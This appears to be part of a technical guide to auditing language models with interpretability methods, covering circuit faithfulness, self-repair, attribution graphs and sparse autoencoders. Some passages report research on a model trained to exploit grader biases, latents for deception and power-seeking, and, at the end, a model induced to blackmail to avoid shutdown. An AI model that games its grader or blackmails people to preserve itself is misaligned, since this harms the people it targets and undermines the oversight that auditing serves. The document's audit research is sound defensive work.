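If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the circuit 3.1 and a fully ablated model 0.5, faithfulness is (3.1 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 87%. Wang and colleagues also report 87%, but they divided 3.10 by 3.56 without subtracting an ablated baseline. Subtracting the baseline can change the result a lot. If the circuit scores 2.5 and the full model 3.0, the simple ratio is 83%, but if the fully ablated model scores 2.0, faithfulness is only (2.5 − 2.0) / (3.0 − 2.0) = 50%.

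A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model does. If a model has two separate circuits that can each perform a task, both are perfectly faithful, but an auditor who found and disabled only one would see the behaviour continue. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checking whether the two still performed alike. They did for random sets of heads, but a search for the sets that produced the largest gaps found differences of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

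### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect-object circuit in several reasonable ways, and its faithfulness score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The score rose when they ablated edges instead of whole heads, and fell when they ablated at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies. It also depended on the values they used to replace the ablated activations.

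| Replacement | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything, including output that never varies | Later layers may receive a state they never normally meet |
| Mean over contrast prompts | Whatever varies between those prompts | The result depends on which prompts are averaged and how many |
| Output from one contrast prompt (resampling) | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Results are noisy, so the auditor needs many contrast prompts |

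Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the parts that make the model produce a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the parts that determine which name it produces.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that setting neurons to zero can easily mislead auditors. Yavuz gave a small Qwen model questions such as which of two cities is a country's capital. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also carried over to new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the answers, because the neurons were adding nearly the same signal every time. The model needed that signal whatever the question was. Many auditors who saw only the zeroing results would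 wrongly conclude that these neurons held knowledge of capitals.

Averaging can also hide failures. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 85%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. An auditor couldn't tell from either figure that the circuit was wrong about the second prompt. Miller and colleagues found similarly wide variation between prompts in the indirect-object circuit. An auditor investigating one incident should therefore test the circuit on the prompt from that incident.

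### Several circuits can fit one behaviour

In very small networks, where researchers can check every candidate, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour with zero error. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit for the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either.

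The intact model does not necessarily use both circuits. Chen and colleagues also ran the model with the smaller circuit removed. The remaining model still contained 93% of the larger circuit, but it chose the right name only 46% of the time, which is about chance. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the larger circuit works only when most of the model is switched off.

They then collected 20 circuits, which shared 11 edges, or 0.15% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them. That overlap is small, but 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly share none, and the 11 edges were over 90% accurate on their own.

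Chen and colleagues cut this core down to three edges that still gave 86.7% accuracy. They run from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero) to the output. But Wang and colleagues had found that 10.7 lowers the logits of names, and in the intact model it works against the right answer. Its success in isolation may be an artefact of setting its other inputs to zero. Without them, the head has nothing to direct its attention and probably spreads it evenly over the sentence. It would then suppress "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once. If so, the three-edge circuit reaches the right answer by a method that the full model does not use.

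Other evidence also suggests that circuits are unstable, including evidence from searches that do not use zeros. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from one standard method by changing only the order in which it examined heads, and from another by changing only the names in the sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found on variants of the same task, such as sentences with different numbers of people. A circuit found on one variant was faithful to another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that swapping in equivalent examples can substantially change the circuit found.

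A circuit that passes the faithfulness test is one set of parts that can produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated in a particular way. To be confident that the model normally uses that circuit, an auditor also needs to show that interrupting it in the intact model changes the behaviour as predicted.

### Self-repair

Ablating part of a circuit can have little effect. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the main name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name-movers, began copying the right name.

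Self-repair can be measured by comparing a part's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the part's output adds to the right answer's logit through the unembedding, with every other part held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the part is ablated and later parts are free to change. If a head contributes 2.0 logits directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6, later parts compensated for 1.4, or 70% of the head's direct effect.

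In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later parts of a 7-billion-parameter model compensate for an ablated attention layer, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, when they ablated layer 18, attention layer 20 began contributing much more to the answer. At middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost logits.

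*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that models of several families and sizes self-repair when a single head is ablated on ordinary text. The amount of repair varied widely between heads and between tokens, and sometimes more than made up for the lost effect. An auditor therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that self-repair hid 70% of the effect.

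A backup head taking over is only one possible cause of the repair. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a logit, and a later neuron normally responds by subtracting 1.4. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.6. No other component has taken over the head's role, and 0.6 is a fair measure of the head's net contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the repair in the last MLP.

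This kind of opposition seems to be common in normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, each layer's update tended to point partly against the previous one, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Changing the strength of the earlier layer's update also changed the strength of the opposition. Some apparent self-repair may therefore be this routine correction disappearing.

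Normalisation can also produce self-repair. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the right answer's logit is 10, of which a head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shortens the stream enough that the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect can offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they regard the figure as a rough guide.

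Self-repair can make an auditor miss an important part. With a cutoff of 1.0 logit, the circuit would exclude the head that contributes 2.0 but whose removal causes a drop of only 0.6. Redundancy can hide a part almost completely. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of their three core edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Testing one edge at a time would therefore have missed all three. According to Rushing and Nanda, a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they would stand out even if ablation understated their effects. Parts near the cutoff are the most likely to be misclassified.

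Auditors can correct for self-repair in several ways:

- Measure each part's direct effect as well as its total effect, and investigate any part for which they differ widely.
- Use means or resampling in place of zeros, which disturb the length of the stream most, and hold the normalisation fixed.
- Use path patching to change one route at a time.
- Ablate parts together. If removing head A costs 0.6, removing head B costs 0.1 and removing both costs 2.1, the extra 1.4 shows that B backs up A.

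*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses joint ablation to find backup heads. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads to an incomplete indirect-object circuit cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, leaving about half the gap. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that a model's capacity to compensate is always present, and that replacing a part's output with zeros, means or resampled values triggers different amounts of compensation. An auditor can test for this by scaling the part's output down in steps instead of removing it outright.

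Rushing and Nanda think self-repair supports the refinement view, because if several heads can each correct the same error in a guess, a later one will act when an earlier one has not. They found that backup name-movers start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the main name-movers normally read. But they also observed informally that induction heads do not seem to be repaired, which suggests that some jobs belong to particular parts, as the circuit view predicts. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a model during training. So dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause of self-repair, can't be the whole explanation.

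### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) explains how to build a graph of the circuit behind one answer to one prompt. The graph's nodes are features instead of whole heads and MLPs, because a single head or MLP often does many unrelated jobs.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the residual stream at each layer, represents it with a few active features, and uses them to predict the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones.
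2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
3. Correct it for the prompt under study. Add "error nodes" containing whatever the transcoder got wrong, and fix the attention weights and normalisation at the values they had in the original model.
4. Calculate the edges. An edge is the earlier feature's activation times the weight connecting it to the later one. If "Texas" has an activation of 3 and its weight to "say Austin" is 0.5, the edge is 1.5. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.
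5. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute least to the answer, then group features with similar meanings.

Ameisen and colleagues typically removed 90% of a graph's nodes while losing only 20% of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph could still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The replacement model only roughly approximates the original. In tests on an 18-layer model, the two had the same most likely next token on 50% of prompts, in a test set that excluded the easiest predictions. The corrected version matches the original perfectly on the one prompt it is built for, but only because error nodes add back everything the replacement model gets wrong, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. An auditor has to check that by intervening in the original model.

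### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have done this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

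In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the direct association with Dallas had determined the answer, changing the state should have made no difference.

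This is good evidence for a two-step computation on this prompt, but it doesn't show how often the model works this way. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from those prompts. Some swaps with places other than US states needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

The original graphs fix the attention weights, so they can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the last token but not why a head attended to "Dallas". A follow-up post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, addresses this by also tracing how features contribute to queries and keys. It confirmed some explanations that the original method could not test, but many questions about attention remain open. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through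 sparse circuits* (2025) trains models to compute in simpler steps that are easier to trace. This may help developers of future models, but not an auditor whose model already exists. Arora and colleagues have also traced a circuit for the state-capital task using ordinary neurons as nodes.

### Does the two-step case contradict the evidence on depth?

Csordás and colleagues found that models did not make greater use of later layers on problems with more steps, and that layers in the second half of Llama worked largely independently. The Dallas case is compatible with both findings because its two steps need only two stages of computation in the right order, which a model with dozens of layers can complete well before the last layer. The findings are evidence against the idea that models use more of their depth as problems get longer, but they do not rule out a short chain of steps.

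The direct route from Dallas to Austin also helps reconcile the results. If a model often has a shortcut as well as a chain, skipping a layer in the chain may do little damage, and an average over many questions will show little dependence on depth. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many of their graphs, earlier tokens have important features only in the earlier layers, while the last token has them throughout. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that erasing earlier tokens has little effect after the middle of the network.

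Smaller models are less reliable at combining facts. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions for three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answered nearly all the single steps correctly but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. They often gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A success in Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore weak evidence about how a small open model handles the same question.

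### Using circuits in an audit

Circuits are most useful for finding out why a model did something on a particular prompt. Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit in the model with a planted objective, which its developers had trained to appeal to supposed biases in its grader. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for the grader's biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Features for recipes contributed more, as if training had also given the model a simple habit of adding chocolate. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". An auditor who ignored weak routes in the graph would have missed one that the answer depended on.

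When the method works, a trained person can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, according to Lindsey and colleagues, though follow-up experiments take longer. That is practical for a few serious incidents, but not for the thousands of prompts an audit might cover. Auditors can also learn little about one prompt from the graph of another, as the comparisons between variants of the same task show.

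Finding a circuit also doesn't rule out other routes to the same behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms running in parallel on almost every prompt they studied. An auditor who disables a circuit for a harmful behaviour should therefore search the altered model again, using new prompts, for any other mechanism that now produces it.

It may not even be clear where a circuit ends. In the second part of the November 2026 study, Yavuz used a two-step riddle whose intermediate step is Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*, and whose answer is Scar, the villain. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question whose answer is "Simba" into the riddle, and the model answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". In one model, copying the right four neurons was enough to change the answer. The effect grew smoothly as Yavuz copied more neurons, with no point at which the circuit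 became complete.

The same kind of patch changed the preferred answer on 28 of 32 questions across the three models. On 17 of those 28, two sets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model had been unsure of its original answer. Any list of the neurons responsible therefore depends partly on the cutoff the researcher chose. Drawing the graph differently might not help. Circuits are also only one way to describe a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes, for example, that researchers in the 1990s described recurrent networks as machines moving between a finite number of states.

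Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method is very likely to miss computations that matter for safety, so finding nothing should only slightly reduce an auditor's concern. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that circuit tracing would reveal such a goal, if it existed, a quarter of the time. If the search finds nothing, the auditor's estimate should fall only to about 8%.

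## Separating overlapping features with sparse autoencoders

The nodes in an attribution graph are learned features, so an auditor can trust the graph only if those features match something the model uses. Researchers learn features instead of reading neurons because, on the superposition view, features overlap across neurons. Superposition could exist in language models even if sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for separating the features, recovered the wrong ones. The existence of superposition and the accuracy of the autoencoders therefore need separate evidence, and most recent experiments test only the autoencoders.

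### Why overlapping directions can work

In a space of d dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. A standard bound guarantees that a space of that size has room for about 28,000 directions if cosine similarities of up to 0.1 are acceptable, and more than 10^17 if the limit is 0.2.

The overlaps cause little error if few features are active at once. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the residual stream with that feature's direction. In d dimensions, each of k other active features adds an error of about 1/√d, positive or negative, so the total error is about √(k/d). With 40 other features of size 1 active in 4,096 dimensions, the error is about 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. With 4,000 active, the error is about as large as the signal. Language seems to suit this scheme because many features apply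 to only a few tokens. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King.

They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of feature values through a narrow layer and recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the feature values, most of them zero, and h has fewer entries than x. Column i of W is the direction for feature i, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

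With b = 0, the earlier example of three features at 120° in a plane gives these results:

| Active features | Wᵀh | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always output the average for the third. Suppose each feature is independently active, with value 1, with probability p. The average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³ if the directions overlap and p(1 − p) if the third feature is dropped. Overlapping is better when p is below 1/3, and at p = 0.01 its error is about 65 times smaller.

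The trained networks followed the same pattern. With five features and two dimensions, they stored only the two most important features when features were often active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, they stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% they stored all five, in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than dimensions, because they had no way to remove the interference. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a follow-up with equally important features, describes an intermediate state in which directions overlap but the network still leaves some features out. A model in superposition can therefore still lack the feature an auditor is looking for.

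A linear probe has no ReLU, so a poor score on a feature does not prove that the model lacks that information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If each feature is active 1% of the time, using a ReLU to zero the negative values of h recovers 99% of the variation in f₁. The best linear readout recovers only 50%, however rare the features are.

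### Superposition in trained language models

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Gurnee and colleagues found some direct evidence in a 2023 study of the Pythia models. In early layers, single neurons responded to a compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other phrases. Superposition predicts this pattern, but Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

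Training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) imagine one on-off neuron that helps predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. A different feature signals each token. The average loss is ¾ ln 3 (0.82) if the neuron fires for one feature and ln 2 (0.69) if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. They also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still hard to interpret.

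Computing with overlapping features is harder to demonstrate than storing them. One group trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 features, and it beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. A later study found that the task's design had accidentally mixed the features, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. A third study got neurons to compute features jointly on a clean version of the task, but only by changing the loss to penalize large errors more heavily.

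Superposition is therefore plausible in language models, which have far more useful properties to track than dimensions to store them in. But according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model is due to superposition.

### From activations to a labelled feature

If an activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, a second network can try to learn the whole set of directions from many examples. For an activation vector x, a sparse autoencoder computes

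f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

Each entry of f(x) is called a latent, a term that leaves open whether it matches a feature the model uses. There are usually many more latents than entries in x. Each column of W_d is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero. The columns of W_d have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

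The penalty also makes activations too small. If the true value is 1, the activation a that minimises (1 − a)² + λa is 1 − λ/2, so λ = 0.2 gives 0.9. Newer designs reduce this problem. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest latents, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent.

To get from activations to a labelled feature, an auditor would proceed as follows.

1. Choose a layer and record its activations on a large body of text. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors. For the open model Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 500 million tokens.
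2. Choose how many latents to train and how many may be active at once. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many latents as dimensions, which gave 73,728.
3. Train the autoencoder and check for dead latents, which never activate. Bricken and colleagues reset theirs to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.
4. Collect passages that activate each latent, weakly as well as strongly, and have a language model suggest a label.
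5. Test the label on new passages. Korznikov and colleagues gave a second language model the label and 100 passages, half of which activated the latent, and scored how often it told them apart.
6. Suppress or amplify the latent in the original model and check that the output changes as the label implies.

The last step can separate latents that look the same. In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of preliminary results, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both responded to the word "green" and promoted similar tokens. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed its answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature fed later features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer about the code for green.

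They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked which feature in each group would affect the output. Given the passages that activated each feature most strongly, it scored 0.457, where 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5. Adding the later features that each one fed improved the score to 0.381. Its predictions were still poor, so an auditor should still test a feature's effect by intervening on it.

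A *transcoder*, the tool used to build attribution graphs, predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it substitutes for the MLP's computation instead of describing one set of activations. Researchers disagree on whether transcoders reconstruct as well as autoencoders do.

A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for several layers, so a feature that persists through the network needs only one latent. It can also learn a shared dictionary for two models, which lets an auditor look for features that only one of them has.

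### What the dictionaries have found

Bricken and colleagues gave an early detailed demonstration of this method on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their autoencoders, with 512 to 131,072 latents, found much more specific units, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language.

In 2024 researchers applied the method to production models. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one of 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were live. Some of the Sonnet latents responded to deception, sycophancy, power-seeking or insecure code, and forcing them on changed the model's output to match. Shi and colleagues caution that the researchers selected successful examples and tuned the strength of each intervention by hand. The researchers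 chose the size of each dictionary, so the number of latents is not a count of the features in the model.

Board games allow a stricter test because the correct features are known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a chess-playing transformer and used their latents to reconstruct the position on the board. The best autoencoders scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for those trained on a transformer with random weights, so they had clearly found something the model had learned. But linear probes scored 0.98, so the autoencoders missed some information that a linear probe could recover.

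Latents can also make circuits smaller. On tests of subject-verb agreement in a 70-million-parameter model, Marks and colleagues needed about 100 latents to explain most of the model's performance, but about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. But their circuits also included the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as separate nodes, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

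### Good scores from random networks

A convincing label does not show that a model learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random numbers in place of the weights. A language model labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the labels to judge whether marked tokens in other passages had activated those latents. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random transformers as for the trained ones.

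Still, the autoencoders may have described the random networks correctly. A random network passes on information about which token it received, so a latent for one word can be accurate without reflecting anything learned. Heap and colleagues found support for this explanation when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, while latents in random ones stayed tied to one or a few tokens. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a latent that responds to the same idea in different words.

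Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained transformer and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The labels for this version's latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder, and it did at least as well at editing facts such as which country Paris is in.

This version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature perpendicular to that point. Chance would give about 0.02 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, but the accuracy of detecting a concept from a single latent hardly changed. That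 test is particularly weak because, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often match a concept by luck.

Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying for auditors. They built activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common, but auditors are often looking for something rare.

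The artificial data may be harder than real activations because its features interfere more. The interference formula gives an error of about 0.45 for 20 active features in 100 dimensions, but would give 0.26 for 160 in 2,304 dimensions. On the other hand, Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent of one another, unlike real features. They present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. The chess results support that reading, because there the better test did separate trained networks from random ones.

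### What reconstruction loses

Researchers can measure how much an autoencoder misses by replacing a layer's activations with their reconstructions and running the rest of the model. Setting the activations to zero raises the model's loss, and researchers often report the share of that increase that the reconstructions avoid, called "loss recovered". *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that this measure makes reconstructions look much better than they are. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, zeroing the layer raises it to 13 and the reconstruction raises it to 3. The loss recovered is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%, but a language model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2.

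Bushnaq prefers to measure the damage by how much training compute would produce an equally bad model. If every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2, a reconstruction that raises the loss from 2 to 2.2 is equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute, even though the loss recovered is 98%. The best result Bushnaq knew of by this measure was the GPT-4 dictionary, which left the model equivalent to one trained with 10% of the compute. Bushnaq guessed that most autoencoders leave the equivalent of 1–10% of the compute or less, even with only one layer replaced.

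Other researchers replied, fairly, that the scaling curve needed for this conversion is hard to obtain, and that an autoencoder can be useful despite a large loss. For example, an autoencoder can show an auditor whether a latent for deception is active without reproducing the model's knowledge of chemistry. But an auditor who claims to have explained a behaviour needs to know whether the explanation includes the parts responsible for it.

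Braun and colleagues trained autoencoders to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. With the same number of active latents, this cut the increase in loss from using the autoencoder's reconstructions by more than half. However, the latents were less stable unless the training also required activations in later layers to match the original model's.

Making the dictionary larger helps less and less. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variation as 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. By this formula, growing the dictionary from 16,000 latents to a million reduces the unexplained share from about 31% to 22%. The formula also implies that no dictionary would bring it below 18.6%, but that floor is an unproven extrapolation for one kind of autoencoder. Engels and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries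 tended to have trouble with the same passages as smaller ones.

### Linear probes do better on known targets

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested autoencoders on a practical safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested the probes on kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes on the full activations worked nearly perfectly and beat probes that used only a few interpretable autoencoder latents. The team had expected the latent-based probes to rely less on accidental patterns in the training data. They decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

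The task arguably favoured linear probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples, so a probe could learn the best direction for that target. An autoencoder is trained without labels and has to divide its latents among everything in the text. Its advantage, if it has one, should appear when labels are scarce or when nobody knows what to look for.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested part of this reply by comparing the two kinds of probe under four conditions: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Autoencoder probes beat logistic regression on some datasets but did worse on average in all four conditions. Simpler methods also achieved similar results to autoencoders in finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data, where autoencoders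 had seemed promising. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, leaves open whether some future form of autoencoder will be more useful.

An auditor who has a known target and labelled examples should therefore start with a linear probe. These experiments provide less evidence about finding unexpected behaviour. Blind audits of models with planted behaviour test that more directly.

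### Latents that depend on the dictionary

If autoencoders recovered the model's own features, training one again should produce the same latents. Leask and colleagues trained two small autoencoders from different random starting points and found that 94% of the latents in the first had a close match in the second. The unmatched latents may matter less than the matched ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface details of the text and tended to fall within the same group of dimensions on every run. An auditor can test a finding that relies on a latent by training a second autoencoder and checking whether that latent reappears.

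Larger dictionaries often split one latent into several narrower ones, but this splitting is not evidence that the model makes the finer distinctions. Makelov and colleagues built data with exactly two features and showed that a random dictionary of 1,000 latents could achieve a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

In *absorption*, a latent that seems to represent a general concept fails to activate in some specific cases. Suppose a model has one feature for words beginning with S and a perpendicular one for the word "short". An accurate dictionary activates both latents on "short", which adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. A dictionary with a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector and adds only √2, about 1.4. Training therefore favours an S latent that does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma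 2 2B. A latent for deception could likewise fail to activate in the one situation where a model has learned to deceive.

A design called Matryoshka makes the first part of the dictionary reconstruct the activations without the rest. This cut the absorption rate on a spelling test from 0.49 to 0.05, but the design explained two percentage points less of the variation in the activations.

Absorption is evidence against autoencoders but not against superposition, because the two features in this example are perpendicular and so do not overlap. Shi and colleagues make the same point about the other failures. They show that the training objective can prefer the wrong latents, but they do not establish how the model stores its features.

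Bushnaq raises a deeper objection, that a model's features may not form a single dictionary. A model might store 1,000 animals as combinations of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits would read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, while others would read the "size" direction, which also applies to houses. The activation can be written as a sum of animal features or as a sum of attribute features, so a dictionary that includes both at full strength counts everything twice. If the dictionary has only animals, a circuit that uses size seems to connect to 1,000 latents, and if it has only attributes, a circuit for elephants seems to connect to 50.

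One commenter objected that, in that case, the attributes are the real features and the animals are just common combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that this would still leave the elephant circuit unintelligible, and suggested first finding circuits in the weights, then seeing which directions they read. Researchers have since split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple components. When they varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, whereas the number of live transcoder latents grew with dictionary size. Researchers have not yet scaled the method to models of the size auditors need to examine.

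### Using autoencoders in an audit

The superposition view gives auditors a reason to search for features that nobody thought to test for. A dictionary helps with this search because it lists candidate features, whereas a probe can find only what its designer chose to look for. However, the list can be too long to manage. With 100 latents active on each token, a 2,000-token transcript produces 200,000 activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

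In the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the residual stream over each whole message before training an autoencoder on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The latents of an ordinary autoencoder mostly concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the averaged one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged latents as a full description of a message 77% of the time. But it picked the right message out of ten only 74% of the time from averaged latents, versus 95% from ordinary ones. An auditor could use the averaged version to choose which messages to examine and the ordinary one to find the relevant tokens.

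Interventions can then narrow down the candidate features. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and tested them in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown but normally refused. Only one feature had later connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Amplifying that feature made the model use blackmail, while amplifying the others did not. This shows that the feature can cause the behaviour, but not that it would become active without intervention.

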